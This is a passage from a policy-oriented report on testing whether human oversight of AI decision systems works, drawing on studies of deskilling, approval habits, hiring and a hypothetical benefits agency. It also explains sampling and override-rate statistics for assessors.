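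In other settings, people rarely appeal. PBS cites federal data showing that US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed only about 0.2% of them. An assessor who examined only how fairly an insurer handled appeals could rate the mechanism highly even though almost nobody used it.

### Skills that fade

An overseer may have enough time and authority but gradually lose the skill that the job requires. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn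 into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

This evidence comes from experienced doctors and real patients, but the researchers observed a change over time without running an experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the decline. The study covers only a few months, so it cannot show whether the decline would continue or whether doctors would recover their skill with practice.

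If this loss of skill is real, it matters for stop procedures as well as for review. A bank that switches off its scoring system needs officers who can still assess a loan by hand. The bank could not detect this loss from its ordinary records, because officers who use the system every day make no unaided decisions for comparison.

### Approval by habit

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on a user's behalf. Many ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, so their users act as overseers many times a day. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It was concerned that people stop paying attention to what they approve. The figure does not prove this, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

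Users can also let the agent act without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for highly experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users, so their greater use of automatic approval does not necessarily mean weaker oversight.

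Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it may be a better use of their attention than approving every action. But a user can also interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood the task or because they have changed their mind. The data do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed. Anthropic also sells the product, so an independent assessor would want to see similar figures from the organisations that use it.

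The number of approvals is a poor measure of how well people oversee AI agents. An organisation that requires approval for every action could have worse oversight than one that requires it only for actions that are hard to undo.

### Users who hand over their judgement

In an ordinary chatbot conversation, the user is the only person who can question the output. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. For example, a user might ask Claude what to say to a partner and send its message word for word.

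The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in about one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even these low rates would affect many users. The risk was higher in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships.

These large-scale field data mostly concern potential harm, because the researchers could see what people wrote to the chatbot but usually not what they did afterwards. Users also tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of human agency, since people may be pleased with a system they have stopped questioning.

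### Cases in which review helped

Human review can work, and some of the best evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database for candidates and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They compared women's chance of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 means parity.

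If Jobindex had contacted the AI's top-ranked candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who ignored the list and searched for themselves reached 0.813, and those who looked at the list and then searched reached 0.854. The recruiters could not see names, photos or gender in the search results, so they were not just adding women to balance the list.

Recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how hard a vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may partly reflect the kinds of job involved. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and those the recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, so human selection reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

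The study measures gender balance, not whether the recruiters chose good candidates, and Jobindex does not know who got the jobs. Kaya also works for Jobindex. Still, the study shows that people can improve on an AI system's output during ordinary work. Jobindex's recruiters had much more freedom to act than the Polish clerks. They could run their own search instead of relying on the AI, and they were responsible for the final list.

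Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that suggests why such results may not hold for better systems. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, a pattern Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more encouraging evidence from a clinical trial of a chatbot that supported patients' consultations with specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians in the chatbot groups from those of physicians without it. This is evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It does not show that they would have caught a serious error, and they may have paid the chatbot little attention.

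The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to lose performance on decisions and did better when the task was to create something. They also tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI, and to lose when the AI alone outperformed people.

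*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a chatbot scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Physicians with access therefore gained little from a chatbot that, on its own, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

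The meta-analysis covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If its pattern still holds, human review will lower average accuracy on a growing number of tasks. Oversight could still be worthwhile, because an organisation may accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for catching a few disastrous or unlawful decisions. Average scores in experiments are a poor measure of whether overseers catch such decisions. An organisation that makes this trade-off should therefore state which errors it expects its overseers to catch, and an assessor should check whether they do.

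### Whether oversight can make bad systems look acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of a system by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official can take the blame when something goes wrong.

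The Polish system fits this argument. The ministry had adjusted the scoring formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the other two, and it later changed these proportions. Clerks could not have corrected that, however carefully they reviewed individual cases. But because clerks had the final say, the ministry could present the system as advisory. The effective checks came from outside the job centres. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis. The government then abolished the system.

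Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* can be read as a reply. It accepts that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that poor design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But it treats these problems as reasons to design oversight properly and to evaluate it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. It also divides oversight into several layers. One person may correct individual outputs as they appear, while others look for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned, and compliance staff enforce the rules. In Poland, someone looking for patterns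 across cases might have noticed that the formula served a quota.

Both positions demand evidence that oversight works, and differ mainly on what should happen while that evidence is missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency has the evidence, whereas the framework offers a way to build and improve oversight but does not require such evidence for approval. The framework is also a design proposal, and its template has not yet been shown to reduce harm in practice.

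The evidence supports Green's view of oversight as many organisations practise it, particularly where staff have little time and a reason not to object. It does not support the stronger claim that people cannot oversee AI, because the Jobindex recruiters improved on the system's recommendations. Green's warning also applies to effectiveness assessments. If an assessor reported that a bank's officers reviewed every refusal carefully, the bank could use the report to defend a scoring system it should not have bought.

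## Turning "a human is in control" into claims that can be tested

The value of such a report depends on what the assessor tested. "A human is in control" is too vague to test, so the assessor has to break it into claims specific enough to turn out false.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. People can reliably avert a risk only if they have causal power (some available action would avert it), epistemic access (they know about the risk and the action), self-control (they can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (they want to do so). The paper argues that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met.

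Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone whose only options are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. For example, a caseworker at a benefits agency might reject a recommendation to suspend a payment, but the payment software suspends it anyway because nobody connected the software to the caseworker's decision. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a worker who can halt a production line has causal power even if halting it is expensive.

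Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what could go wrong and which intervention would help. A caseworker who sees only a risk score lacks it, as does one who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning. Overseers also need to understand the data that go into the system, a requirement that Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention. A caseworker who doesn't know that wage records arrive two months late can't tell that a recommendation is based on wages from a job the claimant has since lost.

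Overseers have self-control if they can choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Self-control therefore depends largely on how the organisation designs the job.

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Prejudiced or poorly motivated overseers fall short of this, but even a conscientious overseer can have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both invite only the best candidates and correct unfair scores. They also warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they think they could not justify overriding it.

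*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that job design affects motivation. Psychologists and computer scientists were asked to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, where the AI was weak, and whether their checking contributed anything. This is evidence of how a small group experienced the work, not of how many errors they caught.

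According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An agency that denies its caseworkers any one of these can't fairly blame them for wrongful suspensions. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the AI Act, because the law is concerned with actions. An assessor who relied only on Article 14 for criteria could overlook a bonus scheme that rewards caseworkers for suspending payments.

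These conditions are not yet specific enough to serve as criteria. An overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, words that Sterz and colleagues keep vague on purpose because different settings need different levels. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough.

### What oversight covers and who does it

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework from the Dagstuhl seminar, requires human oversight to be deliberate. The organisation must assign people to oversight and train them for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. Overseers intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it, and they aim to reduce risk "sufficiently".

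The framework measures oversight by how far it reduces harm, while Sterz and colleagues look at the overseer's situation. An assessor needs to examine both, because a careless team can get good results in a quarter when the system happens to make few mistakes, and well-trained people with plenty of time can still miss errors.

At the hypothetical benefits agency, an AI system compares claimants' records each quarter and recommends suspending 10,000 payments. A caseworker decides whether to follow each recommendation.

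The framework separates the task layer from the oversight layer. At the agency, the task layer consists of the AI system, the caseworkers who use it to decide on payments, and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and procedures that keep this work safe. Caseworkers belong to both layers because they use the system's recommendations and also check them. An assessor therefore has to find out whether pressure to decide on payments keeps caseworkers from checking the recommendations properly.

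The framework further divides the oversight layer into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. At the agency, caseworkers would correct individual recommendations, a data team would look for patterns across thousands of cases, and a legal officer could require the agency to retrain the model. If the system wrongly flagged people with two part-time jobs, each case might look plausible to its caseworker, and only the data team would be likely to notice the pattern. An assessor who tested only the caseworkers would miss the error, or might blame them for it.

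When an overseer misses an error, the framework helps an assessor find out why. Relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it. A workable intervention must also exist. With the old wage records, an assessor could ask whether the date was on the screen, whether it was easy to see, and whether the caseworker knew that an old date made the recommendation unreliable. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, and more training would solve only the last.

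The framework's contributors tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. The benefits agency could easily have the same problem. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) wrote for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently oversee high-impact decisions such as withdrawing funds. If the second caseworker can see the first one's answer, they may rely on it instead of reviewing the case independently.

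### How the standard changes the verdict

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes three increasingly demanding standards of effectiveness, called handover, error detection and synergy. The same quarter's work could pass one and fail another. Suppose 600 of the agency's 10,000 recommendations were wrong, and caseworkers reversed 300 of these but also reversed 400 that were right.

Handover means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The agency would pass if caseworkers safely handled urgent cases by hand during a two-day outage. The evidence must come from people actually taking over, so it would not be enough to check that a mechanism for transferring control exists, as Buscemi and colleagues suggest.

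Error detection means that people identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The caseworkers caught half of the wrong recommendations, so whether they pass the test depends on the share it requires them to catch.

Synergy, in its fullest form, means that people and AI together do better than either would alone. Measured by wrong decisions, the agency fails this test, because it made 700 with the caseworkers and would have made 600 by following every recommendation. The 700 were the 300 errors the caseworkers missed and the 400 they introduced.

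However, the count treats all errors as equally bad. The caseworkers spared 300 people a wrongful suspension but also let through 400 payments that should have stopped. Their work reduced total harm if a wrongful suspension is more than one and a third times as bad as a wrongful payment. Many people would say it is, since a claimant may be unable to pay the rent, while the agency can often recover an overpayment. But that is a value judgement, which an assessor can't settle from the agency's records.

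### Claims for the benefits agency

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test oversight. An auditor could use a checklist of items such as whether a stop button exists or whether overseers have received adequate training. This takes little effort, but ineffective oversight may still pass. Alternatively, researchers could observe whether overseers detect and correct errors. That gives much better evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Someone must also decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by observing overseers where the checklist gives no clear answer.

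Regulators have already published useful material for such criteria. The EDPS checklist, a self-assessment tool and not a formal test of compliance, includes error-detection rates, limits on workload, and the authority to stop the system without fear of reprisal. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says that for human involvement to be meaningful, a person should review the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system, and consider the relevant data. This has to happen for every decision, before it takes effect. Neither document states what share of errors a reviewer should catch.

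The table turns the agency's promise into nine claims. Its thresholds are illustrations, not recommendations from any regulator.

| Claim | Measurable criterion for the quarter | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers catch wrong recommendations | They reverse at least 80% of wrong recommendations and no more than 5% of correct ones | An independent second review of sampled cases; a test with planted errors |
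| Caseworkers know the system's weaknesses | For at least eight of ten sample files, each caseworker correctly explains whether a known weakness affects the recommendation | Test answers; the provider's list of known weaknesses |
| Caseworkers have enough time | Nobody receives more than 20 cases a day, and caseworkers open the claimant's file before at least 98% of decisions | Staff rosters, case allocation records and system logs |
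| Caseworkers have the authority to disagree | Every reversal takes effect before the next payment date, without a manager's approval | Payment records for a sample of reversals |
| Caseworkers have no incentive to agree | Confirming and reversing require equally detailed reasons, and no target or bonus depends on the number of suspensions | Appraisal and bonus rules; a demonstration of the software; confidential interviews |
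| Difficult cases and repeated errors reach someone who can deal with them | A specialist answers 95% of escalated cases within two working days, and the data team investigates any error that caseworkers report three times | Escalation records; a sample of cases that caseworkers did not escalate |
| Staff can stop the system | Any supervisor on duty can halt new recommendations within 15 minutes, and caseworkers can then handle urgent cases by hand for two days | A stop drill; records of earlier stops |
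| Claimants can understand a suspension | After reading their letter, at least 80% of sampled claimants can name the main reason and say how to challenge it | Letters and case files; interviews with claimants |
| Claimants can get a wrong suspension reversed | Someone new to the case decides 95% of appeals within ten working days, and successful claimants receive the missing money within three more | Appeal and payment records; a second review of both appeals and suspensions that nobody appealed |

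Some of these claims are easy to disprove. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the agency needs about 3,300 hours of review each quarter. A caseworker with 400 hours available can complete 1,200 reviews, so the agency needs at least nine caseworkers. If it has four, each case gets less than ten minutes on average, and the staff roster is enough for the assessor to reject the claim about time. If two people reviewed every case independently, the agency would need 17 caseworkers.

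The claim about catching errors needs both of its percentages, because caseworkers could catch every wrong recommendation by reversing all 10,000. The EDPS also suggests tracking how often people override the system, but this is a poor substitute. In the example above, the caseworkers reversed 700 recommendations, or 7%. If they had picked 700 at random, the override rate would have been the same, but they would have caught only about 42 of the 600 errors.

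An average can also hide groups of people for whom human review catches few errors. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers that used automated tools to score job applicants. Most believed that their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence indicated that the decisions were solely automated. In one case study, a manager looked carefully at "green" candidates and only glanced at "red" ones before rejecting them. The agency might have 300 wrong recommendations among cases labelled "medium risk" and 300 among those labelled "high risk". If caseworkers caught 270 of the medium-risk errors and 30 of the high-risk ones, the overall rate of 50% would hide rates of 90% and 10%. The agency should therefore have to meet the criterion for each label separately.

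UK law treats decisions without meaningful human involvement as solely automated, and benefit decisions made this way are significant enough for special safeguards to apply. A finding that caseworkers rubber-stamp one group of cases would therefore suggest that the agency owes those claimants protections it may not be providing.

Criteria can also work against each other. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. These logs give an assessor valuable evidence, but Sterz and colleagues' warning about override reports suggests that they could also discourage overrides. The table therefore requires equally detailed reasons for confirming a recommendation. The agency would have to allow time in the workload for the extra writing.

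Finally, a high catch rate doesn't make a bad system acceptable. If 3,000 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong and caseworkers caught 80% of those errors, 600 people would still wrongly lose their payments. The EDPS states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until the organisation has fixed the problem. The agency could therefore add a limit on wrongful suspensions remaining after review.

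### Explanations and appeals

Claimants can't appeal effectively if they don't know what the agency got wrong. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. The authority considers that an explanation should let people check whether their data was processed lawfully and accurately, and challenge the decision. It separates general explanations of the process from specific ones.

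By that standard, a letter saying that the agency stopped the payment because an employer reported wages of €1,400 for March gives the claimant something to check, while one saying that "our records show a change in your circumstances" is nearly useless. An assessor should also compare the letters with the case files, because a clear explanation may not give the real reason.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that people subject to solely automated decisions must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These four safeguards are also a sensible way to organise an assessment of the agency's appeals, even if its caseworkers do make the decisions. For each safeguard, the assessor can ask how many claimants tried to use it, how long it took and what changed as a result.

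The person who decides an appeal needs the same four conditions as any other overseer. SCL's *Fully automated AI decision-making systems*, an article that reports older ICO views, advises organisations to expect that many challenges could be valid and to give staff the authority, incentives and support to escalate concerns or override the system. An appeals officer who sees only the original score and the first caseworker's note would probably repeat the original mistake.

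Appeal statistics are hard to interpret without other evidence. If 80% of appeals succeed, the appeals officers may be doing excellent work, but the caseworkers may be approving bad recommendations. If only 20 people appeal, the decisions may be sound, or claimants may be unable to find the form. The assessor should therefore also review suspensions that nobody appealed. The agency should state whether payments continue during an appeal, because a claimant who goes ten weeks without income may lose their home before winning.

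### Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

A sceptic could accept all of these claims and still object to the numbers, because nothing in psychology or law shows that caseworkers should catch 80% of errors rather than 75%. Langer and colleagues raise the deeper problem that some requirements have no agreed correct answer. For example, an organisation cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

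The first objection seems only partly right. Any exact line is partly arbitrary, but people can still argue about it sensibly if they know what it implies. If there are 600 wrong recommendations a quarter, catching 80% of them instead of 50% prevents 180 more wrongful suspensions. An agency that prefers the lower figure should have to explain why preventing those suspensions would cost too much.

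The lack of a ground truth matters more for questions of judgement than for factual errors, which an assessor can check against the file. Experienced caseworkers may disagree, for example, about whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. The assessor can have two experts decide such cases independently and measure how often they agree. If they agree on only 85% of cases, it would be unreasonable to require caseworkers to match one expert's answers 95% of the time. The EDPS already recommends that organisations record how often their overseers agree.

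People can disagree about what would make the agency's suspensions fair. One person might want it to suspend the same share of disabled and non-disabled claimants, while another might want the same share of suspensions to be wrongful in both groups. An assessor can test whether the agency meets either standard, but has no special authority to decide which matters more.

The agency would still face these choices if it set no thresholds. As Langer and colleagues point out, without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. The agency should therefore fix its criteria before the quarter begins, so that it cannot adjust the test to fit the result, though it could still choose poor criteria.

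### Who could set them

Lawmakers have the strongest mandate to set the threshold, and an agency could not negotiate one set by law. But a single catch rate is unlikely to suit both benefit payments and radiology, and changing it could take years. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness, and they expect that courts will have to define it. An agency might then not learn the threshold until someone sues the agency.

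A sector regulator could set more precise requirements by collecting results from many benefits agencies, finding out what good teams achieve and raising the minimum over time. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, favour tying oversight to the level of risk and the needs of each sector, but caution that institutional priorities shape AI standards. So far, data protection authorities have mostly described the qualities oversight should have. The ICO plans to use its guidance in a statutory code. The Dutch authority published a framework with four pillars in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Such broad criteria apply to many sectors, but two competent assessors could use them and reach different verdicts on the same agency.

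Thresholds set by the deployer can fit the work closely. The ICO toolkit, for example, has organisations document their own sample sizes, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The danger is that an agency will choose a target it already meets. Readers also can't compare agencies that choose different targets. An assessor can refuse to use criteria that are clearly unsuitable, but will find it harder to object to a target that is merely low.

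Claimants know best how a wrongful suspension affects them. If they judged it five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the caseworkers in the example would have reduced total harm by more than a third, even though they made more errors than the AI system alone. Officials who counted every error equally would call the same work a failure. But claimants do not bear the full cost of wrongful payments, and taxpayers have a legitimate interest too. A representative panel could weigh these harms, but it would need honest information about the costs and would probably not want to set the time limit for a stop drill.

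Dividing the work seems better than giving it all to one of these groups. A regulator could set minimum catch rates after consulting claimants on which errors matter most, and the agency could set stricter operational limits. Until a regulator sets those minimums, an assessor can report that caseworkers caught about half of the wrong recommendations and leave readers to judge whether that is good enough.

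## Evidence from the records of live use

Once the benefits agency has set its criteria, an assessor has to find out whether the caseworkers met them. Much of the evidence is already in the agency's ordinary records, such as decision logs, payment files, staff rosters and appeal letters. The assessor also has to look for cases that never reached those records and repeat some of the caseworkers' work.

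Suppose the agency has improved its system since the earlier example, so that only 200 of the next quarter's 10,000 recommended suspensions are wrong. The assessor doesn't know this figure at the start.

### Which decisions to examine

The assessor first defines the population, which is every decision the conclusion will cover. Here, that is every suspension the system recommended between 1 January and 31 March. This excludes claimants the system should have flagged but didn't. Those omissions mostly cost the agency money, but if the system picked people for extra help instead, they could be its most harmful errors, and the assessor would have to include them.

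Next, the assessor checks that the list is complete, preferably against another department's records. If caseworkers reversed 150 recommendations and confirmed the rest, the payment system should contain 9,850 suspensions. If it contains 9,910, then 60 payments stopped without a caseworker's confirmation. Perhaps the software suspends a payment automatically when a deadline passes, or some reversals never took effect. An assessor who checked only the review log would miss the problem. If caseworkers can change a claimant's data and rerun the system, as Polish job-centre clerks sometimes did, the assessor should count those reruns too, because the log may record them as agreement.

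Outsiders can struggle to get even basic records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the US government for information about a Medicare programme that uses AI to evaluate requests for treatment, and obtained about 1,000 pages. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the pages show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Such records can show that a programme has problems, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing which records are missing.

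### How many cases are enough

Repeating all 10,000 reviews would cost too much, so the assessor draws a sample. If every review has the same chance of selection, a short formula gives the strongest conclusion that a sample with no errors can support.

Let p be the true share of cases in which the review failed. The chance that n random cases contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. The assessor finds the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5% by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

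p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an assessor checks n cases and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 59 clean cases the limit is 4.95%, so the assessor can report a failure rate below 5%. The assessor would need 299 clean cases to report a rate below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to report one below 0.1%.

Even a failure rate just below 5% would mean almost 500 failed reviews in the quarter. A single failure among the 59 cases would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to nearly 8%, and the assessor would have needed 93 cases with only one failure to keep it below 5%. The assessor should fix the sample size in advance, because the formula no longer holds if they keep adding files until the result looks good.

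When the sample is a small part of the population, the upper limit on the failure rate depends on the number of files checked and barely on the population's size. A rule such as "check 1% of cases" therefore makes little sense. In an office with 200 cases, it would mean checking two files, and two clean files show only that the failure rate is below about 78%. In an agency with 10,000 cases, it would mean checking 100 files, which, if all were clean, would show that the rate is below about 3%.

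Professional assessors don't agree on how much to check. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (Therrien and Hastings, 2026) surveyed 17 certified assessors who check the cybersecurity of US defence contractors. When asked what share of accounts or systems they would examine at an organisation with 200 users at four sites, they gave answers ranging from 1–3% to 95–100%. Only two used a quantitative or statistical model, and 12 said their firm gave them no sampling method. This is a small group of volunteers from another field, but oversight assessors have even less shared guidance, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more. Most respondents wanted better guidance but opposed fixed percentages, and the formula suggests they were right.

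Random samples are bad at finding rare, severe failures. Suppose that 20 of the agency's 10,000 cases concern claimants who would lose their homes if their payments stopped. A random sample of 59 files has only about an 11% chance of including one of them. The assessor would need about 1,400 files for a 95% chance. It takes much less work to search for these cases directly, for example by looking for claimants with rent arrears, and to review all 20.

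The assessor should also target known weaknesses, such as recommendations based on late wage records, but must report these results separately from the random sample. If five of the 20 high-stakes reviews failed, that would be alarming, but it would not mean that a quarter of all reviews had failed.

### Repeating the review

For each sampled case, a qualified person reviews the file without seeing the system's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. Auditors call this re-performance and rank it as their strongest kind of test.

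The second reviewer has to establish both whether the decision was wrong and whether the caseworker could have known that. If an employer corrected a wage record a week after the suspension, the claimant still suffered a wrongful suspension, but the caseworker missed nothing that was visible at the time. The agency should count the harm without blaming the caseworker.

To make this distinction, the assessor needs to know what was on the caseworker's screen. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion thread on a European Commission website, one contributor points out that many organisations can show that someone overrode a recommendation, but far fewer can show what that person saw. Another, Royce Priem, argues that some of this information is lost unless the system captures it at the time. Forum comments carry no authority, but Priem is clearly right about any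 system that overwrites its data. If the agency updates wage records in place, an assessor who checks in April will see the April record instead of the one the caseworker used in February.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For a benefits system, it doesn't specifically require a record of what the reviewer saw. The agency would have to arrange that record itself before the quarter begins.

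Repeat review can uncover errors that would never lead to a complaint. The UK Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the department checked 203 summaries and that 45 (22%) failed. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, so they can't complain about it. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were. The check covered only the AI's output, so it doesn't show how many of the errors the officials noticed.

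Second reviewers also make mistakes, and when wrong decisions are rare, their false alarms can outnumber the real errors. Suppose a reviewer examines 300 confirmed suspensions, four of which were wrong. If the reviewer mistakenly objects to 2% of the 296 sound ones, they will raise about six false alarms. Another expert should therefore review every disagreement before the assessor counts it as a failure.

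### Why an override rate proves nothing by itself

The agency's caseworkers reversed 150 of the 10,000 recommendations, an override rate of 1.5%. A manager might present this rate as proof that the caseworkers think for themselves. The table shows how many wrong decisions would remain, depending on how many of the 150 reversed recommendations were wrong.

| Wrong recommendations reversed | Right recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions remaining |
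|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 200 |
| 60 | 90 | 230 |
| 0 | 150 | 350 |

The same override rate could leave anywhere from 50 to 350 wrong decisions. In this example, the second review finds that 60 of the reversed recommendations were wrong and 90 were right. The caseworkers therefore corrected 60 of the original 200 errors but introduced 90 new ones, which raised the total to 230.

This calculation assumes that every recommendation is either right or wrong, and that every reversal takes effect and either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong decision. It also counts all errors equally. If a wrongful suspension is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment, the caseworkers reduced total harm even though they increased the number of errors.

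The caseworkers did much better than chance at choosing which recommendations to reverse. Only 2% of all recommendations were wrong, so 150 random reversals would have corrected about three errors, while the caseworkers' 150 corrected 60. They seem to be good at noticing suspicious cases but too quick to reverse them. A second look at each proposed reversal might prevent many of the 90 new errors and would require only 150 extra reviews.

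The assessor can learn whether the overrides raised or lowered the number of errors by reviewing just those 150 files. Estimating the share of errors the caseworkers caught is much harder, because the missed errors are scattered among 9,850 confirmed suspensions. If the assessor reviews 300 of these at random and finds four errors, the best estimate is about 131 missed errors, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35 to 335. The caseworkers might therefore have caught anywhere from 15% to 63% of the wrong recommendations.

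A larger sample or a test with planted errors would narrow this range. If the agency can do neither, it should admit that it doesn't know the true figure. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's AI agents are reliable enough to use, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption, which seems the right rule here.

Regulators may still give overrides some weight. Colorado's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that presume an AI score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed the score before or while making the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) lists evidence an employer can use to rebut this presumption, including independent analysis of substantial other information, enough time, authority and expertise to conduct the review, and a decision that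 differed from the AI's output. The law takes effect in January 2027, although a court order has put enforcement on hold.

The last item on Colorado's list is weak evidence of good oversight, since the benefits agency could offer 90 harmful reversals as examples. Colorado asks only whether the AI influenced the decision, and a departure from the AI's output is relevant to that. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends judging the quality of oversight by combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

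### Following escalations and appeals to the end

A log entry that reads "escalated to specialist" shows only that someone requested a review. The assessor should follow a sample of these cases to the end and note when the specialist answered, what they decided and whether the payment changed. The assessor should also work backwards from outcomes, for example by looking for the appeal or escalation that led to a claimant's back payments in March. If there isn't one, staff may be correcting mistakes informally, which helps those claimants but means the data team never learns about the errors.

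*Just AI Governance* recommends checking whether a different person re-examines each appealed case, how long appeals take, how often they succeed and how often the same problem returns. Suppose an agency suspends payments because wage records arrived late, and 12 claimants win their appeals. If the agency repays those 12 but leaves payments suspended for everyone else with the same problem, its appeals process works only for the people who use it.

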